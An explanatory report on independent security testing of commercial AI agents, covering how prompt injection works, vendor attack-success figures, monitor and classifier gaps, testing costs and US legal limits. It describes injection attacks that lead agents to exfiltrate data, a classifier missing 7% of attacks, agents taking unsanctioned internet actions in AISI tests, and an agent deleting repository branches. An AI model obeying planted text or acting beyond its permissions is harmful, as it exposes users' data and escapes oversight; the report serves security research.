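# Independent security testing of commercial AI agents: what it costs, who gets access, and what it can verify

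## What is tested, and who tests it

In independent security testing, people outside a company attack its AI agent to find out whether a criminal could turn it against its users. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening web pages, editing files or sending email, and chooses each step itself. Commercial examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software on a developer's computer, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent inside it. The vendors publish figures on how well these products resist attack. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, each company tests its own systems by its own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results.

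### The parts of an agent product

An agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs a human, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Anthropic divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness, the tools (such as a mailbox, calendar or terminal) and the environment, which is the machine and the files, websites and networks the agent can reach.

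Newcomers tend to overlook the harness. A model only produces text. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* explains that the harness turns that text into shell commands, file reads and network requests, and holds the permissions and approval rules. The harness is the security boundary when no person checks each step.

A tester also has to account for the service that the vendor runs on its own servers. This service includes the model, along with filters whose code the customer never sees. The vendor can change them overnight without the customer installing anything.

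Suppose a developer turns on Claude Code's "auto mode", in which software approves the agent's actions in the user's place, and asks the agent to fix a bug that a stranger has reported on a public project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checks involved. The harness sends the request to the model, which returns a tool call, a piece of structured text requesting the bug report. The harness then fetches the report. Before the text reaches the model, a filter on Anthropic's servers scans it for planted instructions and adds a warning if it detects any.

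When the model tries to open a link in the report, the request first goes to a classifier, a second model that stands in for the human approver. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations to keep a misled agent from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool outputs to keep an attacker's text from reaching the classifier. The linked page then passes through the same server-side filter as the report.

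Finally, the model proposes a shell command to reproduce the bug, which the classifier also checks. If the classifier allows it, the command runs on the developer's machine, with access to any files and passwords the developer's account can reach, and the output returns to the model for the next round. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness returns the decisions to the user. The user may then add little protection, since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

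### Prompt injection

The bug report and the linked page in this example both came from strangers, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, text that the agent reads gets it to act for the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild case in which someone asks an assistant to compare apartments against a list of wishes. One listing contains text telling any AI that reads it to choose that apartment regardless of those wishes. If the attack works, the user gets a poor recommendation.

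It can work because the user's request and the listing reach the model in the same stream of text. Vendors label the parts by origin, but models follow the labels only loosely. The programmer Simon Willison describes experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models rely more on a passage's style than on the tags that mark its source (Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*).

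A user can ignore bad advice about apartments, but may not get the chance to stop an agent that acts. In OpenAI's other example, a user asks an agent to deal with the overnight email, and one of the messages leads it to look up the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. The trick is the same as in the apartment listing, but this agent has access to a mailbox and the authority to use it, so an outsider can use someone else's account without a password. That makes it a computer security problem rather than a problem with the quality of answers.

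OpenAI calls prompt injection a long-term challenge, comparable to online scams, and has said it may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). If that is right, no test will certify an agent as immune, and the useful results will show how hard an attack is and under what conditions it works.

### Three objects of testing

Those conditions include what the tester attacked. A headline about "the safety of Claude" or "the safety of GPT" may rest on a test of the bare model, the model in its harness, or the deployed product with all of the vendor's filters running, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

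The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models hacking tasks with the developers' own cyber filters deliberately turned off. Some of these tests went wrong in July 2026. According to Willison's account of the institute's incident report, AISI found 19 instances across 122 evaluation attempts in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, which AISI had given them access to. Most involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The episode is good evidence of what the model can and will do without the filters, but it doesn't show whether a paying customer's copy, with the filters on, would do the same.

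Changing one harness setting made a threefold difference in how often attacks on the same model succeeded, in a test that Anthropic published in August 2026 with its decision to make auto mode the default. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic hired, attacked several models inside Claude Code and Codex with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten attempts each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, the attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts (137 of 720) with "Full Access" and, using the same scenarios, in 5.83% (42 of 720) in "Auto-review" mode.

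The setting made almost no difference for Anthropic's own models. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three models tested. With the permission checks bypassed, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) was 0.09%, or less than one success per 720 attempts. The zero is very weak evidence of what auto mode adds, although Anthropic presents it as a result about auto mode. The models ignored nearly every attack without it, so its filter had almost nothing to block.

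Trajectory Labs also did not test the full products. It connected both agents to a browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions, so Anthropic tells readers to treat the figures as a measurement of "the underlying model". That description doesn't fit the Codex figures, which depended heavily on the permission mode. A closer description would be a model in its harness with part of the vendor's service switched on. The figures also apply to particular versions, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new Auto-review the week before, which could change them.

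Vendors sometimes also publish figures for a single component. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and recorded what the auto-mode classifier let through. After Anthropic hardened the classifier in response, it still missed 7% of the attacks. This is consistent with the zero, because the 7% covers only dangerous actions that reached the classifier, while the zero covers whole attacks, nearly all of which would have failed at the model.

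The reverse mistake is to infer that a product is safe because its model is robust. Elad Meged, an engineer at the security firm Novee, attacked the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own public code repositories, and extracted secrets from Anthropic's pipeline. He told Help Net Security that prompt injection was only the way in. The flaws were in the harness, which approved a command because it looked safe and then published the output by default. Neither decision was wrong on its own, and testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system from a component examined in isolation.

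### Four kinds of tester

Trajectory Labs, Meged and AISI have very different relationships with the companies whose systems they tested, although all three are outsiders and news reports tend to call them all "independent". The most important differences concern money, selection and control over publication.

| Tester | Who pays | Who selects the tester | Who may hold back the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
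| Independent researcher | The researcher, an employer or a grant; sometimes a bounty afterwards | Nobody: the researcher picks the product | Nobody, unless the researcher has accepted a program's terms |
| Commissioned evaluator | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, as far as the contract allows |
| Embedded evaluator | The vendor, or the evaluator's own funders | The vendor | Depends on the agreement |
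| Government institute | The state | The state, though it needs the developer's cooperation for non-public access | The institute, and the developer where the access terms give it a say |

Independent researchers test agents without being hired by the vendor. Johann Rehberger, for example, spent $500 testing the coding agent Devin. Researchers are still independent if the vendor pays them for their findings afterward. Anthropic paid Meged bounties for several rounds of findings, but it had not hired him to look for them.

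When a vendor commissions an evaluation, it chooses and pays the firm that does the testing. This doesn't necessarily bias the measurements. Trajectory Labs, for example, kept its scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not tune its models to them. The vendor is more likely to influence which tests take place and which results become public. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that grant non-public access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

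Embedded evaluators work inside the company, and most of the arrangements date from the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it stresses its right to explain in public the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that allow OpenAI to ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

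Funding arrangements differ even within one company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the consulting firm Accenture directly but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

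Embedded evaluators have the best access, but most of their work does not test whether agent products resist attack. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assignments at OpenAI cover whether models covertly work against their developers, what happens during training, and how good the company's alignment tests and monitoring are. None of them tests whether a customer's agent will follow instructions in a stranger's email.

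Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't depend on the vendor for income. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that the developers then fixed. But an institute cannot test an unreleased model, or one with the filters off, unless the developer provides it.

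### Flaws, unwanted outputs and claims

Testers also differ in whether they report jailbreaks or security flaws. A user who gets a chatbot to write a rude poem has performed a jailbreak, which means the model has produced text that its maker didn't want. Only that user sees the poem. A security flaw lets someone see or do what the owner of the account or machine has not permitted. OpenAI makes roughly this distinction in its bug bounty program, which pays for reported flaws. The program covers prompt injections when the researcher shows a realistic attack path that could expose user data.

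An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Anthropic classes this as overeager behavior, a separate category from honest mistakes and prompt injection. Such a fault may be expensive, but it does not show how well the agent resists attack.

Some attacks are hard to classify. In August 2026 Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that by his count worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated it as a prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic one because the model never follows an attacker's instructions. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know which of the vendor's statements the attack contradicts, though it makes little difference to the person whose computer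 is compromised.

Those statements are safety claims, which differ from flaws in that they can be true or false. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for finding out which. Anthropic made two claims about auto mode that summer. One was that none of 720 attempts succeeded in a particular test. Rehberger's attack does not contradict that claim, because it was not among the 720. The other was Cat Wu of Anthropic's statement, in a public conversation with Willison, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". That is much harder to reconcile with an attack that works four times out of five, unless "every attack" means only prompt injection in the narrow sense.

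Anyone outside the company who wants to check such claims needs to know what could get in the way of a test and what the finished test would prove about the product on sale. The obstacles include cost, contracts, the law and the vendor's own defenses. For example, OpenAI notes that its monitors can catch prompt-injection research on its platform as well as real attacks.

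## What a test costs

In 2025 Johann Rehberger paid $500 for 30 days' access to Devin, Cognition's coding agent. He found that text planted on a web page could let an attacker take full control of the machine Devin works on. He reported this to Cognition on April 6, and the company acknowledged the report a few days later. Rehberger then asked about the status of a fix and about coordinating publication. After more than 120 days without an answer, he published the attack on his blog, Embrace The Red, in *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, so that users could protect themselves.

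By then Cognition had introduced a cheaper plan. According to the price tracker AIStack Today, the entry price fell from $500 to $20 a month in April 2025, the month of Rehberger's report. Cognition retired the $500 plan a year later, writing in *New self-serve plans for Devin* (2026) that it had been too expensive a starting point for many teams. Cognition's *Self-serve plans* now lists a free plan with limited use, Pro at $20 a month, Max at $200 and Teams at a minimum of $80.

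Someone repeating Rehberger's test today could therefore get access for $20. That helps a tester who needs a few runs much more than one who needs hundreds. Before the 2026 change, according to AIStack Today, the $500 plan included 250 units of computing work, or $2 a unit. Cognition charged $2.25 a unit on the cheaper plan, so 250 units would have cost $562.50.

### The parts of the bill

Rehberger's $500 paid for access, which is only one part of the cost of a test. The whole bill is roughly:

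*total cost = subscription or license + (attempts × cost per attempt) + attack servers and test accounts + (hours of skilled work × hourly rate)*

Each attempt costs money because the agent has to carry out its task again, reading pages and calling tools until it finishes or the attack succeeds. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a program that writes prompt injections and revises the ones that fail, limits the number of tries per scenario for this reason. A subscription normally includes some usage, so a customer pays extra for attempts only after that allowance runs out.

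The third term is usually small. Rehberger needed a web page, a public bug report for Devin to read, and a server that would show whether he had gained control of the machine. He set these up quickly because he had most of them ready from earlier work, which a newcomer would not. A tester also needs accounts to attack, since using a stranger's account would put a real person's data at risk. To test an agent that reads email, for example, the tester needs one mailbox to send from and another for the agent to read, containing plausible messages worth stealing.

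Published figures tend to omit the cost of skilled work. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimate that setting up a single agent benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. Someone also has to read the logs. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs when log analysis showed that one of their agents had seen test data in advance, which invalidated its results.

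### Subscriptions, seats and sales contracts

The prices in the table are from late 2026. The ChatGPT prices come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, the Claude Team prices from Anthropic's help pages, and the Devin prices from Cognition's plan list above and its *Billing* page. The other Claude prices come from outside sites. Those for individual plans are from CostBench's *All Claude Plans & Pricing*, which last checked them in June, and the Enterprise price is from AI Toolbox.

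| Product | Price | Obstacle for an individual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Pro, which includes the coding agent Codex | $100, $200 or $500 a month | None apart from the price |
| Claude Code and the browser agent Claude in Chrome | $20 to $200 a month | None apart from the price |
| Devin, individual plans | $20 or $200 a month | None apart from the price |
| Devin Teams | $80 a month minimum | None: one person can pay the minimum |
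| Claude Team | $25 or $125 per seat a month | At least two seats |
| Claude Enterprise | $20 per seat a month, plus usage | At least 20 seats, billed annually |
| Devin Enterprise | A rate set in each customer's order form | Sales contract |

Anyone with a credit card can buy a consumer agent or a coding agent. The two-seat minimum on Claude Team adds little to the cost, because testing a shared workspace takes two accounts anyway.

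The enterprise products are much harder to get. A lone tester would have to buy 20 seats of Claude Enterprise and leave 19 unused. At $20 per seat per month, that comes to $4,800 a year, and Anthropic charges for usage on top. Cognition doesn't publish a price for Devin Enterprise, so a tester would have to negotiate with Cognition, which could decline to sell to someone who wants to attack its product.

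A free trial would solve part of the problem if it gave the tester a tenant, which is a customer organization's separate area of the service, with its own users, data and settings. Anthropic offers trials only to Enterprise customers who buy through its sales department, according to its plan comparison.

This also limits which safeguards an individual can examine. Claude's Enterprise plans include audit logs and role-based access (administrator control over which employees may use which functions), but the Team and individual plans do not. A tester with a $20 subscription can attack Claude Code but cannot check whether a company's administrator would see the attack in the logs or could have prevented it with role-based access.

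Microsoft sells its office agent, Copilot Cowork, as part of a larger package, so a tester pays for the whole package to test the agent. Claude for Operators' *Plan Comparison* lists the package at $99 per user a month.

Even on the cheaper plans, it is hard to predict how many attempts a subscription will cover. Anthropic says its larger individual plans have five and ten times the weekly limit of the $20 plan, but doesn't say how many tasks that allows. OpenAI says usage depends on the model, the amount of text it processes, its reasoning and its use of tools. The fastest setting, available only on the $500 plan, uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate. Customers who reach a limit can buy credits to continue using Codex, but support staff cannot reset the limit.

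Scripts can reduce the manual work of running hundreds of attempts, but OpenAI prohibits automatically extracting data from ChatGPT Pro, so a tester would have to check whether a planned script is allowed. Running the attempts by hand avoids that question but takes longer.

Testers can instead use the API, which lets their own software call the model for a fee based on the amount of text processed. Anthropic's larger individual plans include $100 or $200 of API credit a month. But an agent built on the API runs in the tester's own harness, so the results don't apply to the product Anthropic sells.

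### What one attempt costs

Published costs per run range from less than a tenth of a cent to more than $60. At the low end, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a total cost of $0.358 for 460 prompt-injection trials on small, cheap models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku. It concludes that controlled tests of this kind don't need large computing resources. That's true for an experiment on how injections work in a simple agent, but it's a poor guide to the cost of testing Claude Code or Devin, where a task may involve dozens of steps with a far more expensive model.

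Some trials in that experiment did not test the attack, because the agent could finish the task without calling a tool and so never encountered the planted text. A tester still pays for these runs but should not count them as attacks that the agent resisted.

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) is closer to a test of a commercial agent. It measured prompt injection against web agents that used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a simulated online shop. API fees came to about $850, including failed or discarded runs, comparison runs without an attack, and the automated judging of results. A budget that covers only the final, successful runs will be too low.

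Measurements of ordinary tasks, without an attacker, give a better idea of the range of costs. For a leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on coding, web browsing, science and customer service tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the costs on the same leaderboard by benchmark. Web browsing tasks had a median cost of $0.92 and a maximum of $5.37. A set of coding tasks had a median of $3.26 and ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the harness.

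*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on 200 questions for $200. Testing two competing products on the same questions cost $35 and $18. The study limited its tests of commercial agents to those 200 questions because running every product on every benchmark would have been too expensive.

Long security tasks cost more. In *MobileCybench* (2026), agents searched Android apps for vulnerabilities, and in one setting runs cost an average of about $8 to $66. The cost depended heavily on the agent. On the same home automation app, GPT-5.5 in the OpenCode harness cost $65.80 a run, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code cost $7.68. These agents were looking for flaws in other software, so the figures don't measure the cost of attacking an agent. They are still a guide to what a long run with a recent model can cost, and an agent under attack may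 run for just as long.

Testers can control costs by capping spending on each run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares AI agents on offensive and defensive security tasks, sets a dollar limit per run and reports how success changes at lower limits. If a prompt-injection test hits its limit before the agent reaches the planted text, the result will look like successful resistance.

### A worked budget

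To support a vendor's claim that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts, even if every attack fails. A later section explains the statistics. Those attempts would cost about $600 at $2 each, or $6,000 at $20 each. Both prices are illustrative. The lower one is close to the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the higher one is within the range for long tasks with expensive models.

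Running 300 attempts costs $600 at $2 each, or $6,000 at $20 each. This tests one version of the product on one surface, which is a channel through which an attacker's text reaches the agent. An agent that reads web pages, email and shared documents has three surfaces, and each needs its own test because an agent that resists attacks in web pages may not resist them in email. If the vendor releases a significant new version every three months, a year of testing requires 3 × 4 × 300 = 3,600 attempts.

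The table adds the other parts of the formula, using values assumed for illustration: a $200 subscription, $50 a month for servers and accounts, labor at $100 an hour, 40 hours to set up each surface, and five minutes to review each attempt. The setup time is in line with the person-week that Kapoor and colleagues report. The calculation leaves out any usage included in the subscription.

| Item | One surface, one version | Three surfaces, four versions over a year |
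| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attempts | 300 | 3,600 |
| Subscription | $200 | $2,400 |
| Servers and accounts | $50 | $600 |
| Skilled work | $6,500 (65 hours) | $42,000 (420 hours) |
| Attempts at $2 each | $600 | $7,200 |
| Attempts at $20 each | $6,000 | $72,000 |
| **Total at $2 an attempt** | **$7,350** | **$52,200** |
| **Total at $20 an attempt** | **$12,750** | **$117,000** |

In the smaller test, labor is the largest cost at either price, and a tenfold increase in the price of an attempt less than doubles the total. If the researcher works for free, the total falls to $850 at the lower price, which is one reason people do so much of this testing in their own time or on an employer's salary. In the larger test at $20 an attempt, running the agent costs more than the labor, and unpaid work no longer makes the test affordable.

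Repeating only the 1,440 Codex attempts from the Trajectory Labs test would cost between $2,880 and $28,800 in usage at the illustrative prices.

A tester who wants to cover many kinds of attack needs even more attempts. The catalog that Damianakis and Psounis use contains 132 narrowly defined ways of constructing an injection. Trying each one once in a single scenario takes 132 attempts, so a tester with 300 attempts could cover two scenarios and have 36 attempts left. They also cite a test of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in which the attacker had 150 attempts at each scenario. At that rate, 300 attempts would cover exactly two scenarios.

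The tester may not know how many versions to budget for. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an API address without notice, so a test that takes several weeks can end on a different system from the one it started on. Vendors can also change the filters on their servers without notice. A careful tester would repeat some early attempts at the end to check for such changes, which adds to the cost.

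### Large evaluations

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $40,000 and covered nine models and nine benchmarks, with one run for each combination of model and harness. Ndzomga later counted about $46,000 for 242 runs, each of which took one agent through a whole benchmark. The median cost of testing one agent on all the benchmarks he selected was about $800, but a single benchmark could cost as much as $2,829.

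*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, reports that the leaderboard had grown to 26,597 task runs by April 2026. It estimates that repeating each of the original measurements eight times, to check the agents' consistency, would raise the cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000. It also reports that the leaderboard paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

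The newer figures in *EarlyEval* (2026) are similar. Running one agent once on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars. Running a related benchmark that includes images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models.

The harness can affect the cost of a test as much as the model does. The Hugging Face article describes a $22,000 study by Exgentic that found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. On the same set of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and completed 40%, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. Someone building a test agent can therefore save a lot by choosing a cheaper combination, but someone testing a product has to use the harness that comes with it, whatever the cost.

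These evaluations all measure how well agents do useful work, not how well they resist attack. A security test costs about the same per run, because the agent reads the same pages and calls the same tools whether or not an attacker has planted something in them, though the known ways of saving money work less well for security testing.

Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since very easy and very hard tasks don't help tell agents apart. This removes 44 to 70% of the tasks and still puts the agents in nearly the right order. It is much worse at predicting an agent's actual score, especially when the agents use an unfamiliar harness. That is acceptable for a buyer who only wants to know which of two agents is better, but checking a vendor's claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed requires predicting the actual score accurately. The selection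 rule would also fail on a well-defended product, because few attack scenarios, if any, would have a success rate of 30% or more.

*EarlyEval* saves money by predicting how a run will end and stopping it early. On ordinary tasks, this preserved the agents' success rates and ranking. But if 99% of attacks on a product fail, a predictor could be right 99% of the time by always predicting failure, and it would miss every successful attack the tester was looking for. Testers should check how many successful attacks such a predictor misses before using it in a security test.

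### Testers of unreleased models

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported on the problems of organizations that evaluate frontier models (the leading companies' most capable models) before release. These problems differ from those of a researcher with a subscription, and larger budgets solve only some of them.

These evaluators often share one access point to the model with other testers. The developer limits how many requests the access point accepts, so the evaluators soon reach the cap and cannot run large evaluations in the time available. Some told Axios they now get days instead of weeks. An evaluator who can pay for 3,600 attempts still can't run them all if the access point will process only a few hundred before the release date.

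Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks to companies giving access voluntarily, which obliges evaluators to stay on good terms with them. A paying customer depends less on the vendor's goodwill, although the vendor can still close the account.

Computing costs are also rising as the tests get bigger. Another potential expense is buying unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, who heads EquiStamp, said that to do this responsibly the company would have to buy such flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments drive up prices.

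Measuring how well a model can hack may require buying a secret vulnerability, but a tester who wants to know whether a shopping agent obeys instructions hidden in a product listing needs to write the instructions and doesn't need to buy a vulnerability. News reports about the cost of "AI safety testing" rarely distinguish between these two kinds of test, so a reader could easily conclude that only large organizations can test agents.

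### Finding a flaw and measuring a rate

Rehberger's work is the best evidence that testing doesn't require a lot of money. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts he published in a single month in 2025. They cover more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules and Amazon Q Developer, and three of the posts are about Devin. He was still finding flaws a year later, when Willison described his attack on Claude Code's auto mode. Rehberger also observed that once he had led an agent to a website he controlled, attacks often worked more or less on the first try.

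Automated searches for attacks can also be cheap. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a program that uses a coding agent to discover prompt-injection strategies. Its preparation phase cost about $20 in API fees, not counting an existing Claude Code subscription. According to the paper, methods that train an attacking model by trial and error may need 10,000 queries to the target and cost more than $100 against a model such as GPT-5.

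These examples suggest that a cheap subscription is often enough to discover a flaw. They don't show how often a cheap search finds nothing, because a list of published flaws leaves out failed searches. Rehberger also relied on years of experience and equipment he already owned. Under the formula, his time would cost much more than his subscriptions.

Finding a successful attack also becomes more expensive as products improve. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. For an attack that works 80% of the time, this is 1.25 attempts, or $2.50 at the lower illustrative price. Trajectory Labs measured a success rate of 0.09% for Anthropic's models without permission checks. At that rate, the first success would take about 1,100 attempts on average and cost $2,200 at the lower price or $22,000 at the higher one.

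A skilled attacker should do better than this calculation suggests. The 0.09% is an average over a fixed set of scenarios, but a person who sees an attack fail can change it or switch to a weaker part of the product. Rehberger's attack on auto mode, for example, exploited a different kind of weakness from the prompt injections in Anthropic's published test, so the rate from that test is a poor guide to what it cost him to find the attack.

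Measuring a low rate takes hundreds of attempts, even if all of them fail, and the tester has to repeat them for each surface and version that the claim covers. For products that individuals can buy, money therefore limits measurement much more than discovery. But for enterprise agents, a 20-seat minimum or a refused sales contract can stop the test before the first attempt. Research credits and bounty payments can cover some of the cost, but a tester usually has to accept the vendor's conditions to get them.

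## Whether the researcher is allowed to test

A $20 subscription entitles the customer to use the agent but does not by itself give permission to attack it. A researcher in the United States has to consider her contract with the vendor, the vendor's power to close her account without going to court, two federal statutes, and the rights of anyone else whose systems the agent interacts with during the test. A test can be legal and still breach the contract.

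### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern individual ChatGPT accounts in most countries outside Europe, forbid customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" on the service. A prompt-injection test tries to do this wherever the vendor has filters in place. The terms list bypassing as one way of interfering with or disrupting OpenAI's services, so a researcher could argue that a few quiet attempts on her own account disrupt nothing. But the terms make no exception for good-faith research, so she would be relying on her own interpretation. A business account doesn't avoid the problem, because the June 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for businesses and developers has almost the same wording.

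All three vendors of the agents discussed so far ban reverse engineering. OpenAI bans attempts to discover the "source code or underlying components" of its services, and Anthropic tells customers not to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" its products. Both make an exception where the law doesn't allow such a restriction. Sending an agent a malicious email and watching what it does isn't reverse engineering in the ordinary sense. But a tester who wants to know why the attack worked may go further and unpack the harness or get the agent to reveal its hidden instructions.

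Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* are broader. Customers may not "attempt to derive or gain access to any software component" of the service, or use the service beyond the access granted. Under the current terms, an attack like Rehberger's on Devin might be a breach, since he gained control of a machine that Cognition runs. Cognition also forbids using its services to develop competing products, which could be a problem for a security company that sells its own agent.

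Rules on automation affect any researcher who needs hundreds of attempts. OpenAI bans automatic data extraction. Anthropic has a broader ban on access "through automated or non-human means" unless the customer uses an API key or Anthropic has explicitly allowed it. Testing through the API is therefore contractually safer, but it doesn't give access to the finished product.

Some software companies also restrict what customers may publish. Oracle has long required customers to get its consent before publishing benchmark results for its databases. OpenAI's Terms of Use have no such clause, but they require customers to follow a separate policy on sharing and publication. A researcher who publishes an attack success rate for ChatGPT is more likely to get into trouble for how she obtained the number than for publishing it.

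If OpenAI took action over a breach, most disputes would go to private arbitration, but the terms let either side ask a court for an order to stop unauthorized use or abuse.

### Losing the account

OpenAI may suspend or delete an account if it determines that the customer broke the rules or that their use could cause risk or harm to anyone. The customer can appeal to the support team. Subscription payments are generally non-refundable. Customers may not share accounts, so a suspended researcher who borrowed a colleague's login would put the colleague in breach too. Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) allows the company to monitor usage to enforce its rules.

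A researcher whose account is suspended can lose much more than the subscription fee. ChatGPT Pro includes Codex, so if she is suspended for attacking the browser agent, she also loses the coding agent she may use for the rest of her work.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or what the researchers had done.

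It does describe the case of one of its authors, the artist Reid Southen, who was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney banned him, then banned the two further accounts he opened to finish the project and kept the subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who try to violate intellectual property rights.

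The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes another case, in which researchers studying jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions and partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese. They also attacked chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and did not report any trouble.

These cases are weak evidence of how often vendors ban people who test agents today, because they date from 2024 or earlier and the two with details involved an image generator and a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues themselves describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Vendors may well tolerate a known researcher like Rehberger, who reports flaws to them, but a newcomer whose account triggers an automated monitor has no such reputation.

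### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main American law against hacking. It covers accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access one is allowed. The government can prosecute violations, and the owner of the computer can sue.

A paying customer is authorized to log in, so the question is whether attacking the agent exceeds that authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a license-plate database had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. This helps a researcher who stays within her own account. But the Court left open whether limits written into a contract, such as a vendor's terms, can count as limits on access.

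According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the act for good-faith security research. The department's definition, which Longpre and colleagues reproduce, covers researchers who test a computer solely to find or fix a security flaw, design the test to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to improve security or safety. A careful prompt-injection test fits this definition better than much other AI research. Someone who tests whether a chatbot produces hate speech, for example, may not be looking for a security flaw.

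The policy doesn't stop a vendor from suing. It states how prosecutors will use their discretion, and a later administration could change it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that guaranteed protection from prosecution may require legislation.

As evidence that the legal danger is real, they cite a February 2024 case in which OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the New York Times's copyright suit, alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. It's not a very good example, because OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit, not suing a tester. But it does show that an AI company was willing to describe unwelcome prompting as hacking in a court document.

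### The refused copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act was meant to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films and software. It generally forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. An AI product's software is probably under copyright, and its logins, usage limits and filters might count as such measures. If they do, a researcher who gets past them could be sued.

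Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumventing copyright protection systems, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. According to the final rule in the Federal Register, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years.

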